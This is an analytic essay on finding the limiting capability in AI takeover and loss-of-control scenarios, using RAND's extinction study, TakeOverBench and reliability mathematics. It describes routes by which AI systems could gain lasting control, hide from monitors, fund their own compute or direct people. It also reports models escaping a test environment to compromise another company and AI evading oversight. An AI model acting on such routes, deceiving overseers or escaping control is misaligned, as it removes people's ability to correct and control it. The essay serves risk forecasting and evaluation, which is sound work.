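# Identifying the limiting capability in an AI takeover scenario

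## What it means for one capability to limit a takeover scenario

In an AI takeover scenario, AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry before the technology existed. Policy documents usually use the term "loss of control" instead. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others give credence to outcomes as severe as human extinction.

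Concrete scenarios are scarce relative to the amount of debate. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. They counted a passage as a scenario only if it described in detail how events led to the outcome, or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. Only 12 of the 40 gave enough detail about the outcome for the team to estimate its economic cost.

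### Components, routes and the binding component

Causal detail matters because it lets an analyst break a scenario into components, each of which is a task or capability the scenario needs. Suppose a group of AI systems escapes its developer's control, rents the computers it runs on for two years, and ends up operating the power stations and factories on which those computers depend. This scenario has at least three components. The first is physical action, the ability to move, repair and build things. The second is sustained funding to pay for computing every month. The third is strategic coherence, the ability of many copies to keep to one plan through setbacks and changed circumstances.

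A route is a set of components that together would be enough for the outcome, and one scenario may have several. In one route, robots do all the physical work, so the AI systems need no human labour. In another, the systems pay people to do that work, which requires less advanced robotics but more money.

The binding component, also called the limiting capability or the bottleneck, is the one whose improvement alone would bring the outcome closer. If the systems in the example can already fund themselves and keep to a plan, but no robot can maintain a power station, then better robots would help on the first route, while better planning or more money would not. If hired people can do the maintenance, robotics is no longer the limit and something else is, perhaps the money for wages. Some scenarios have no single binding component. When robots and funding both fall short, for example, improving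 only one of them does not bring the outcome closer.

In Scientific American, a RAND researcher writing about a team's study of human extinction described a scenario in which every component is necessary. An AI system would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems such as the means to launch nuclear weapons, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

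The first item on that list is a goal, and the other three are abilities. Bengio and colleagues treat the propensity to undermine control, the capability to do so, and the environment in which people deploy the system as three separate factors. For convenience, analysts of the limiting capability normally assume that a system has the propensity and ask how far it could get if it tried. Their answer therefore doesn't estimate how likely a takeover is.

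### Why the binding component may not be the obvious one

The hardest component of a takeover scenario is not necessarily the limiting one, because difficulty depends on who is attempting it and what they already have. CSIS's 2026 guide *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes this in terms of gates and ladders. A gate is the point past which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is the stock of expertise, money, materials and access with which that actor can reach the gate, and AI may add rungs. Building an electricity grid is harder than renting a server, but the grid already exists, so a scenario in which people hand over its operation does not need AI systems to build another.

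The most frightening component is also a poor guide to which capability is limiting. In the CSIS picture, the height of a gate represents difficulty, not how bad the outcome would be. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The two studies measured different things, and a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, but together they suggest that novices were limited by the laboratory work, even though the written knowledge is more alarming.

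The limiting capability in a takeover scenario could easily be one that researchers have discussed little. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 empirical studies against eight properties that threat models connect with loss of control. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, while autonomous replication had two, which pointed in opposite directions. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence on the safety debate, and the counts mostly reflect where researchers have looked, so they don't show which capability is limiting.

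### Capability and access

A component can fall short because the system cannot do the task, or because it can but lacks the necessary connection, authorisation, money or equipment. Stix and colleagues distinguish capabilities, affordances and permissions. A capability is what a system can do under ideal conditions, with good prompting and sufficient resources. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its environment provides, such as internet access or an email account. Permissions are the authorisations to use them. For instance, an AI system may have an affordance that lets it read a social media site but no permission to post there.

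Either a system's capability or its access can limit a takeover scenario. Bengio and colleagues note that a system with access to cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, whatever the two models could do in principle. When access is the limit, a more capable model doesn't bring the scenario closer, but a change in company policy can do so overnight. When capability is the limit, a more capable model does bring it closer, and giving a weak system broad permissions adds little for the moment.

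It is not always clear whether a model fails a task because it lacks a skill or because it lacks something else, such as a legal identity. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing. Whether the next model generation would help depends on the reason for the failure, which a pass or fail result alone does not show.

A capable system may also obtain access that nobody meant to give it. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Stix and colleagues had earlier suggested that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more affordances and permissions. So an analyst who finds that access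 is the limit still has to ask how much capability a system would need to get past that limit.

### Where the lists of components come from

Many component lists trace back to a table in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The table lists nine dangerous capabilities that the paper says developers should test their models for.

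| Capability | What it covers, in general terms |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems |
| Deception | Making people believe false things, and keeping the story consistent |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing people's beliefs and getting them to act |
| Political strategy | Gaining and using influence among many actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Getting existing weapons or helping to build new ones |
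| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them |
| AI development | Building or improving AI systems |
| Situational awareness | Knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, testing or use |
| Self-proliferation | Operating outside its original environment, with its own revenue and computing |

Two of the three components in the earlier example are in the table. Strategic coherence is close to long-horizon planning, and sustained funding is part of self-proliferation. Physical action has no row. Shevlane and colleagues wrote the list for people testing general-purpose models and called it non-exhaustive, so the gap is not an oversight. But anyone who treats the nine rows as a complete set of takeover components leaves out a capability that could be the limiting one. Shevlane and colleagues also noted that users, hired people or other AI systems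 can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks. Because of this substitution, a low score on one row need not stop a scenario.

In their view, the riskiest scenarios combine several of these capabilities. They left which combinations would be most dangerous to further research, and the question remains open. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two groups that campaign on the risk of human extinction from AI, built a website called TakeOverBench on the nine capabilities. It tracks how far benchmark scores have progressed towards four takeover scenarios. Both groups concede that nobody knows exactly where the red lines are.

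A model's score on the site depends heavily on where 100% is set. The site at first set 100% on one measure at a time horizon of eight hours, meaning that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Under the site's announcement, a commenter from METR, the organisation that produces the measure, replied that 40 hours was METR's working lower bound for takeover, then softened this to an initial guess at a warning threshold. In January 2026 the site's maintainers switched to 40 hours, which lowered the score of a model with an eight-hour horizon from 100% to 20%.

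Bengio and colleagues give a shorter list for loss of control, also non-exhaustive: agentic capabilities (acting and planning autonomously), deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Uuk and colleagues list eight properties: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that fitted training but fails outside it), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward signal), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Five items appear in all three lists when matched by meaning rather than label: planning or agency, deception, persuasion, situational awareness and self-replication. Political strategy, weapons acquisition and AI development appear only in the 2023 table. None of the three lists has an entry for physical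 work.

Bengio and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require, and that capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a system has crossed a threshold. Stix and colleagues find no agreement on which capabilities are necessary, which smaller skills make them up, or where the critical thresholds lie. For example, researchers disagree on whether the risks classed as autonomous replication require a system to be able to copy itself at all. Uuk and colleagues declined to combine their eight judgements into one because the threat models treat the properties as necessary contributors, nobody has shown that they would be jointly sufficient, and no validated model describes how they combine. Anyone who names a limiting capability is therefore relying on their own assumptions about how capabilities combine,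 and should state them.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control, and that they could not yet use several of them together over long periods in real environments. The Hugging Face incident five months later involved a chain of skills used together on real systems, so the claim about combining capabilities needs reassessing, although a break-in at one company is far less than lasting control.

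### Who needs the answer

A forecast of when a takeover scenario could happen depends on when AI will gain the last capability the scenario requires. Fast progress on a benchmark is a reason to forecast an earlier date only if the benchmark measures that capability. A forecaster who averages progress across all the capabilities will predict too early a date whenever a necessary one lags.

A Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper on tripwires, the capability levels that trigger a response agreed in advance, observes that most AI evaluations use tasks much easier than a catastrophe would require. Failing such a test is reassuring, but passing it is little evidence of whether a model could do the harder tasks. The paper proposes pairing tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that evaluators could in principle run and use for key decisions. These tests are expensive, which is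 a reason to focus them on the limiting capability. CSIS similarly asks evaluators to name the bottleneck that a model removes or weakens and the human and physical constraints that remain.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, but regulators have limited staff to check the assessments. Stix and colleagues advise them to restrict deployment contexts, affordances and permissions now, since the dispute over capabilities will not end soon. This would deliberately make access the binding component. It would also make the systems less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to weaken the restrictions.

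The analyst first fixes the outcome and lists the routes to it, because a capability can be limiting only relative to a route. The next steps are to identify the level of each capability that a route requires, calculate which one falls short, and then review the evidence on where AI systems stand. Physical action, sustained funding and strategic coherence are each plausible limits and need separate tests. Because capabilities grow at different speeds, the analyst then asks how the limit will shift before choosing warning signs. An observer who chooses them earlier risks tracking a capability that could improve for years without bringing the outcome any closer.

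## Fix the outcome and list the routes to it

An analyst has to name an outcome before asking which capability limits it, because an AI system can be close to one outcome and far from another. A system that could keep copies of itself running on rented computers might still be unable to repair a power station. This inability matters only if the scenario leaves no humans to do the repairs. Ajeya Cotra, who works on whether AI systems could take over the world, argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) that takeover is confusing to forecast, partly because it is unclear what would count as a takeover.

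### Four outcomes and what each one needs

Human extinction requires the most capability from AI systems that intend to survive it. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Its machines would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply, buildings and chips, and to grow they would have to mine materials and build factories. In her view, AI systems would need to reach this point before killing the last person, because otherwise they would be "taking themselves down with us". A system indifferent to its own survival, or a person using AI as a weapon, would not have this reason to wait.

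Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while they still depend on people for key physical tasks. This route doesn't require robots that can do everything, but the systems do need some hold over people, such as wages, persuasion, threats, or authority that people have already given them. They also need to stay strategically coherent for a very long time, because the people who run the power stations can stop work, organise and try to take control back.

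A population of AI agents could also sustain itself outside human control without taking control of people. The agents would run on computers, electricity and networks that people maintain for their own purposes, so they would not need to act physically and would need little influence over people. They would also need little strategic coherence, since copies can persist without sharing a plan, as computer worms do. They would still need to pay for or take computing, and to replace lost copies as fast as defenders removed them.

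*How AI could put humanity at risk* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI agents working as a swarm might be only months away from being able to seize the internet. They would use a botnet, a network of machines linked by malicious software, and could cause billions of dollars in damage. The article adds that such attacks might not end humanity, and that some experts find the idea of bots overtaking the entire internet far-fetched. But agents could persist without controlling the entire internet, so the experts' doubt is more about the size of the outcome than about whether it could happen at all.

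A crisis exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, started from a similar outcome. Participants advising the US president learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies, militaries and society. The exercise is not evidence that agents could do this, but it separates detection from control, since the participants knew about the agents and still had to work out how to respond.

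The smallest of the four outcomes is an unauthorised deployment inside one company, in which copies of a model run on the developer's own computers for purposes the developer has not approved. The company pays for the computing and its staff maintain the machines, so the model needs neither funding nor physical action. It does need access to the internal systems, the ability to hide from a fairly small number of people and monitoring tools, and enough planning ability to use the time before it is discovered. The company can shut the deployment down once it finds out, so this outcome isn't a takeover. It belongs in the comparison because it could be an early step towards one of the larger outcomes.

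| Component | Extinction, with AI systems surviving | Lasting control, humans still working | Agents persisting outside control | Unauthorised deployment in one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical action by machines | Necessary in full | People can do the work | Drops out | Drops out |
| Funding for computing | Necessary until the systems run the infrastructure | Necessary until they have control | Necessary, unless agents take computing without paying | Drops out |
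| Strategic coherence | Necessary | Necessary for as long as control lasts | Mostly drops out | Necessary while the deployment lasts |
| Influence over people | Necessary until machines can do all the work | Necessary throughout | Mostly drops out | Necessary only inside the company, if at all |

"Robotics is the bottleneck" is therefore incomplete without a named outcome. It could be true if the outcome is extinction or lasting control without human workers, but it is false if the outcome is a population of agents on rented computers, which needs no robots. Two analysts who disagree about the bottleneck may have different outcomes in mind.

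### One working route is enough

The outcome occurs if every component of at least one route works. Safety engineers use the same structure in fault trees, which are diagrams that join causes with an "and" when an accident needs all of them and with an "or" when any one is enough.

Suppose that AI systems could gain lasting control either with robots or with hired people, and that robots will be good enough in ten years while the hired-people route will be open in four. Cutting the wait for robots to eight years would not bring the outcome any closer. Robotics would limit the scenario only if something blocked the hired-people route, or if that route took longer than the robots. The same holds for any component: it limits the whole scenario only if it blocks every route or if the routes around it are slower. (Working out which of these is the case takes some arithmetic with thresholds and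 dates.)

The simplest case is a component that every route shares, which analysts can look for by comparing the lists. TakeOverBench lists capabilities for each of four takeover scenarios: weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and manipulation, self-improvement, and collusion among AI systems in powerful positions. Long-horizon planning and situational awareness each appear on three of the lists, but no capability appears on all four. If the lists are read literally, no single missing capability would block every route.

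The exception in each case is self-improvement, for which the only capability listed is AI development. A model that was excellent at AI research and nothing else would have no means of gaining control over anything, so the list probably names the capability that starts the route and leaves out the ones that would have to follow. A complete list would almost certainly include long-horizon planning, which would then be on all four routes. The routes may appear to share no capability only because the list is incomplete.

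### RAND's study of human extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, RAND, 2025) is a study of possible routes to a single outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American that the team set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One sound scenario would have refuted it. The team asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

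The team defined the outcome so strictly that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would not meet the definition, because more than 800,000 would survive and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. With a looser definition, such as the end of organised government, some of the obstacles the team found would disappear.

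The team examined three means, and reached a different verdict on each:

- For nuclear war, they found no plausible way for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction.
- For pathogens, they could not determine whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI system would have to take further action to reach them.
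- For malicious geoengineering, meaning the deliberate release of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, they found what the report calls "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But they thought it unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about.

In the nuclear case, the limit depends on the outcome. For nuclear war, the limit is access. According to the Los Angeles Times, the team judged that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command and control systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments put AI models into the chain of decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access. For extinction, removing the safeguards would not be enough, since the team expected some people to survive even the launch of every existing warhead. Better AI would not change that unless it also led to new weapons.

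The verdicts assess each of the three means separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, also reports the team's view that a capable adversary might combine several means. Each would then have to achieve less, so a combination is a separate route with lower thresholds, and it could succeed even if each means fails alone.

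From these three cases, the team drew four conditions that it called jointly necessary: the objective, control over physical systems, persuasion with concealment, and operation without human maintainers. Each condition also gives observers something to watch for, but only if it is necessary on every route.

### Where the four conditions stay necessary

Of the four requirements, the objective of causing extinction is the least certain to be necessary. RAND's team argued that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three cases unless an actor intended it, because the obstacles are too great to overcome by accident. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, describes an unintended route in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN story from 2026. If escaped AI systems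 did not care about people and had any goal that more computers would help them reach, they might make the world uninhabitable for people. This route requires a great deal of physical capability but no intention to kill anyone. The smaller outcomes don't require that objective either, since a goal of continuing to run or finishing a task would be enough.

Extinction still requires control over physical systems, but that control has several separate components. Launch systems, chemical plants and laboratories have different owners and protections, and progress towards controlling one does not bring control of the others closer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and that their builders work to much stricter engineering standards. An observer who saw AI systems running chemical plants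 would therefore learn very little about how close they were to controlling nuclear weapons. For lasting control, by contrast, AI systems could reach the machinery through the people who operate it. A population of agents on the internet would need no machinery except computers that other people keep running.

RAND's list pairs persuasion with concealment, although a route may need only one of them. Capable robots could replace the people an AI system would otherwise have to persuade, but the system might still have to hide the robots' purpose. If people openly hand over authority because AI systems do the work better, neither persuasion nor concealment is necessarily a serious obstacle. In the internal-deployment case, concealment is almost the only obstacle.

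To cause extinction, an AI must be able to operate without human maintainers if it has to act after society begins to collapse, which is the reason Vermeer gives for this fourth condition. The reason clearly applies to the pathogen case, where The Sociable lists survival without human maintainers among the requirements. For geoengineering, The Sociable lists only three minimum capabilities: organising chemical manufacturing on a large scale, hiding the intent and the effects, and having the objective. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the warming would continue without further action. On that route, an AI seems to need the fourth condition only if it wants to survive, and RAND's claim that all four are necessary looks too strong. How hard it would be for AI systems to run without human labour is a separate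 dispute.

Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure for them. If so, the ability to operate without people would still be necessary for extinction, but the systems could acquire it after gaining control. An observer who waited for it as a sign of danger might not see it until after the point of no return.

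### The missing route

The Existential Risk Observatory, which helped to build TakeOverBench, makes the objection about timing in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argues that RAND's team gave no reason why a future AI system should limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and that the team left out the most important threat, loss of control. It adds that an actor taking power shows enough strength to stop resistance and seldom kills everyone in the territory. Once AI systems have control, they can bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time.

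The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of its population of nine million. This shows that a country may give up after very few deaths. But the German army had already invaded, so the death toll is a poor measure of the force that produced the surrender. The occupation also ended after five years, so Germany gained control but didn't keep it. The example supports the claim that lasting control may need fewer deaths than extinction, but it gives little support to the claim that AI systems could achieve such control.

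In the comments under the post, one reader replied that critics should first name a strategy RAND had overlooked, since even a superhuman system has a limited set of tools. The reader added that RAND had deliberately restricted its study to extinction. The Observatory's side answered that control makes extinction much easier, because whoever rules a population can use it for their own ends and has no need to hurry. The reader is right about the scope, and the Observatory's argument doesn't affect RAND's verdicts on the three means it studied. But the argument does bear on the claim about the four conditions, because that claim covers every possible route to extinction and the team derived it from only three.

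This is the missing-route error, the mistake of treating a component as necessary because every route on an incomplete list requires it. Slower routes are easy to leave out. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one AI researcher responding to an expert survey says humanity could lose its power quickly, through a rogue AI event, or more gradually, in a process that the researcher and others call gradual disempowerment. RAND's three means are all attacks, so they don't include the gradual path. If people give up power bit by bit because delegating benefits them, the capability to seize power may hardly matter, and the limit may be how much people are willing to delegate.

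### Every added route is a guess

Some sceptics think the lists are already too speculative. Khlaaf tells Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, says that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence are handwaving, and that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

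Xing also gives a reason to distrust routes that look complete on paper. He says blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available, but the weapons are not widespread because laws, regulation and policing control the supply chains. A route described as "obtain the design, then build it" omits the main constraint, which is access to those supply chains. He makes a similar point about viruses, where sequence, temperature and ordering all have to be right and one mistake can ruin the result.

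The story also shows how easily one route can split into two. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios, finds it easy to imagine a smarter AI system tricking a person into doing the laboratory work. Soares suggests that an AI system might do the work itself in an autonomous laboratory. Larsen's version depends on deception and Soares's on laboratory automation, so evidence against one does not rule out the other. Neither man shows that his version would work, and the fact that a route is easy to imagine is only weak evidence that it would.

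Soares replies to the sceptics that the details don't matter. He argues that an AI system that had improved itself without people's help would find methods no human has thought of, and would not need to take anyone's weapons because it could make its own. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI, admits in the Los Angeles Times that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

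Soares has a point that people cannot list every option open to something much more capable than they are. But his argument still depends on a limiting capability, the ability of AI systems to improve themselves without people. Observers can measure progress on that, which partly meets Khlaaf's demand. They can't yet test whether self-improvement would lead to power over the physical world, which Xing doubts.

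The two objections concern errors that push an estimate in opposite directions. Leaving out a route that would work makes the scenario look further away than it is, and can also lead to the wrong component being identified as binding. Leaving out a component within a route makes the scenario look closer than it is. Adding a vague route to avoid the first error can easily lead to the second, as probably happened with TakeOverBench's one-item list for self-improvement. A route is worth adding once someone has spelled out its components well enough for a critic to say which one fails.

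### A short procedure

1. Name the outcome, including who is still alive, who does the physical work and whether people could reverse it.
2. List the routes, and write down every component that each one requires. Include at least one slow route and one in which people supply what the AI systems lack.
3. Mark the components that appear on every route. If a component is missing from only one list, check whether that list is complete.
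4. State what the list leaves out: routes that nobody could describe well enough, combinations that nobody examined, and outcomes that might come first.

If the outcome is lasting AI control while humans still work, a first list might have three routes: robots do the physical work, AI systems hire or persuade people to do it, or institutions gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. Funding the computing is an obstacle on the first two routes, but on the third the institutions pay for it themselves. Strategic coherence also looks essential on the first two, but it might be unnecessary on the third, where many separate systems could end up in charge without a joint plan. So no component is certain to be shared by all three routes, and anyone who claims that funding or coherence limits the whole scenario has to argue that gradual handover is blocked or slower than the other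 two.

The list leaves out the route in which a group of people use AI systems to seize power and then lose control of the systems. It also omits Soares's self-improving system, because nobody has described the steps between its research ability and its control of anything. An analyst could still name a binding component from these three routes, but should say that the result holds only for those routes.

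## Calculate which component binds

The analyst can calculate which component binds by assigning a date, a probability or a level to each component in the list of routes. The right kind of number depends on how the components combine, and the same list can have different binding components under different assumptions. The takeover figures in the worked examples are illustrative, so only the method applies to a real scenario.

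### Last arrival

The simplest model assumes that each component becomes good enough on a known date and that no component can make up for another. A route is ready when its last component arrives, and the scenario is ready when its first route is:

$$T = \min_{r}\ \max_{c \in r}\ T_c$$

Here $T_c$ is the date on which component $c$ reaches the threshold that route $r$ requires.

Suppose AI systems could gain lasting control by two routes, both of which need planning and funding. On route A, robots do the physical work, and on route B, people do it under the systems' direction. The numbers are years from now.

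| Component | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 | 2 |
| Funding | 1 | 1 |
| Robots | 8 | not needed |
| Directing people | not needed | 4 |
| **Route ready** | **8** | **4** |

The scenario is ready in year 4, and the binding component is the ability to direct people. Robots arriving in year 5 instead of year 8 would not change either result, because route B would still open first.

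If the systems could direct people in year 1, planning would become the binding component and the scenario would move to year 2, when planning arrives. Gaining the ability to direct people three years earlier would therefore bring the outcome only two years closer. If planning slipped to year 6 instead, it would bind on route B and delay the whole scenario to year 6, because route A would still lack robots.

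In the original example, planning has two years of slack and funding has three, because either could arrive as late as year 4 without delaying the outcome. Directing people has no slack. Robots have unlimited slack, because route B doesn't need them.

Because both routes need planning and funding, the formula can also take this form:

$$T = \max\big(T_{\text{planning}},\ T_{\text{funding}},\ \min(T_{\text{robots}},\ T_{\text{people}})\big)$$

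A government that stopped AI systems from ever directing people would delay the scenario by four years, until robots opened route A. If it stopped them from ever planning well enough, it would block both routes for good, even though planning isn't the binding component. So progress on the binding component matters most to a forecaster, but another component may be more worth blocking.

### Uncertain arrival

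Nobody knows the dates that the last-arrival model takes as inputs. Suppose that planning arrives in year 2 with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise in year 7, and that directing people arrives in year 4 with a probability of 70 percent and otherwise in year 6. Funding still arrives in year 1 and never matters. If the two uncertain dates are independent, route B has four possible histories:

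| Planning | Directing people | Probability | Route B ready | Binding component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | Year 4 | 0.42 | Year 4 | Directing people |
| Year 2 | Year 6 | 0.18 | Year 6 | Directing people |
| Year 7 | Year 4 | 0.28 | Year 7 | Planning |
| Year 7 | Year 6 | 0.12 | Year 7 | Planning |

The expected date is 0.42 × 4 + 0.18 × 6 + 0.40 × 7 = 5.56. Averaging each component first gives year 4.0 for planning and year 4.6 for directing people, and taking the later of the two gives a forecast of year 4.6. That is almost a year too early, because a late arrival of either component delays the route even if the other arrives early.

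Project schedulers call this effect merge bias. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, illustrates it in its guide to project schedules with two tests that must both finish before a building is complete. If each has a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36 percent. A third such test lowers it to 22 percent. A route with many components is therefore likely to open later than the forecast for any one of them suggests.

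The usual remedy is a simulation that draws a random date for each component from its range, finds which component binds, and repeats this thousands of times. GAO describes a simulation of the schedule for a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas that put completion between March and May 2012. The required date was August 2011, and the government accepted the building in December 2011. The simulation correctly showed that the required date was unrealistic but overestimated the delay, as the actual date fell among the earliest 10 percent of its results.

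The simulation also shows how often each component binds, rather than identifying just one. In the example, planning binds 40 percent of the time and directing people 60 percent. GAO calls this share risk criticality when it applies to the steps of a project. The share can be used to calculate the effect of a component arriving sooner. The expected date would be 0.4 years earlier if planning came a year earlier in every history, and 0.6 years earlier if directing people did.

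The component most worth investigating can differ from the one that binds most often. Here, news about planning would change the forecast more than news about directing people. An analyst would expect the route to open in year 4.6 after learning that planning would arrive in year 2, and in year 7 after learning that it would arrive in year 7. The two possible pieces of news about directing people would lead to forecasts of year 5.2 and year 6.4.

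Capabilities rarely arrive independently, since one advance in training may improve several at once. Suppose directing people can be late only if planning is late too. Each component's odds are unchanged, but the chance that route B opens in year 4 rises from 42 to 60 percent, and its expected opening moves from year 5.56 to year 5.2. An analyst who assumes independence without grounds will tend to predict that a route opens later than it does.

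Having several uncertain routes also makes the scenario's expected date earlier. Suppose robots have a 20 percent chance of arriving in year 3 and otherwise arrive in year 10. Their average date is 8.6, which is later than in the first example, but the scenario's expected date falls from 5.56 to 5.37 because route A now has a 12 percent chance of opening in year 3, before route B can. An analyst who dropped robots because of their late average date would miss this.

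### A chain of probabilities

Many claims about takeover concern whether it will happen rather than when. The usual model is a chain of steps that must all succeed, with a probability for each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose that for route B, over some fixed period, the probability is 0.9 that AI systems can fund themselves, 0.8 that they can then plan well enough, 0.3 that they can then direct people, and 0.7 that they can then keep control. The product is 0.151, or about 15 percent.

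Reliability engineers measure how much each link matters by asking how fast the total rises as that link improves. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, credits the measure to Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. For a chain of independent links, it equals the product of all the other links:

$$I_i = \frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

| Link | Probability | Birnbaum importance |
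|---|---|---|
| Funding | 0.9 | 0.168 |
| Planning | 0.8 | 0.189 |
| Directing people | 0.3 | 0.504 |
| Keeping control | 0.7 | 0.216 |

Adding 0.1 to the probability of directing people adds 0.050 to the total probability of success, while adding 0.1 to the probability of funding adds 0.017. A link's importance also equals the total if that link were certain, so perfect funding would raise the chance of success from 15 to 17 percent, and perfect direction of people would raise it to 50 percent. In *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes on reliability, Vatn (2021) connects this result with the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

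That conclusion depends on measuring improvement in percentage points. Raising any link by a tenth of its own value raises the total by a tenth, so raising directing people from 0.3 to 0.33 has the same effect as raising keeping control from 0.7 to 0.77. The claim that the weakest link matters most therefore assumes that a percentage point is about equally hard to gain anywhere in the chain. That could easily be false, since the weakest link may be weak because progress on it is harder.

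The rule reverses when any one of several independent components is enough. Vatn shows that the most reliable component then has the highest importance. Suppose one route has a 60 percent chance of working and another has 20 percent. The chance that at least one works is 68 percent. Adding ten percentage points to the likelier route raises this to 76 percent, while adding ten to the other raises it only to 72. An analyst looking for the binding component should therefore start with the most promising route and look for its weakest link.

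#### Do long chains understate the danger?

The best-known chain of premises in this field is in Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10 percent. The premises, as listed in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), include that it will be feasible to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion, that some capable systems will seek power, and that this will permanently disempower humanity. Only some of the premises concern capability, and the first combines several capabilities. A low probability for one premise therefore shows where the argument is weakest but does not identify the limiting capability.

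The main objection to such chains is that they produce probabilities that are too low. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Soares leads, argues that people estimate each step's probability from how things look today, when they should assume that every earlier step has already happened. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver's low estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. If Trump had kept winning for months, Silver would by then have learned a lot about Trump's strength.

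In a takeover chain, it is easy to use a step's overall probability instead of its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose AI systems have an 80 percent chance of planning well enough and a 30 percent overall chance of directing people, which they can't do without planning well enough. Once planning has succeeded, the chance of directing people is 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5 percent. Using 30 percent instead lowers the total for the chain from 18.9 to 15.1 percent.

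Yudkowsky also complains, as quoted in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so enough steps can drive the total towards zero. An analyst who never goes above 80 percent will get at most 33 percent from five steps and 11 percent from ten, whatever the subject. Carlsmith acknowledges both worries, that it may be hard to update far enough on earlier premises and that the verdict may depend too much on the number of premises. He also treats his estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false.

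The multiplication is still correct if the probabilities are properly conditional and every step is necessary. The criticism also affects the total more than the choice of binding component. If the true values in the example were 0.99 for funding, 0.98 for planning and 0.97 for keeping control, the total would be 28 percent instead of 15, but directing people would still be the binding component by a wide margin.

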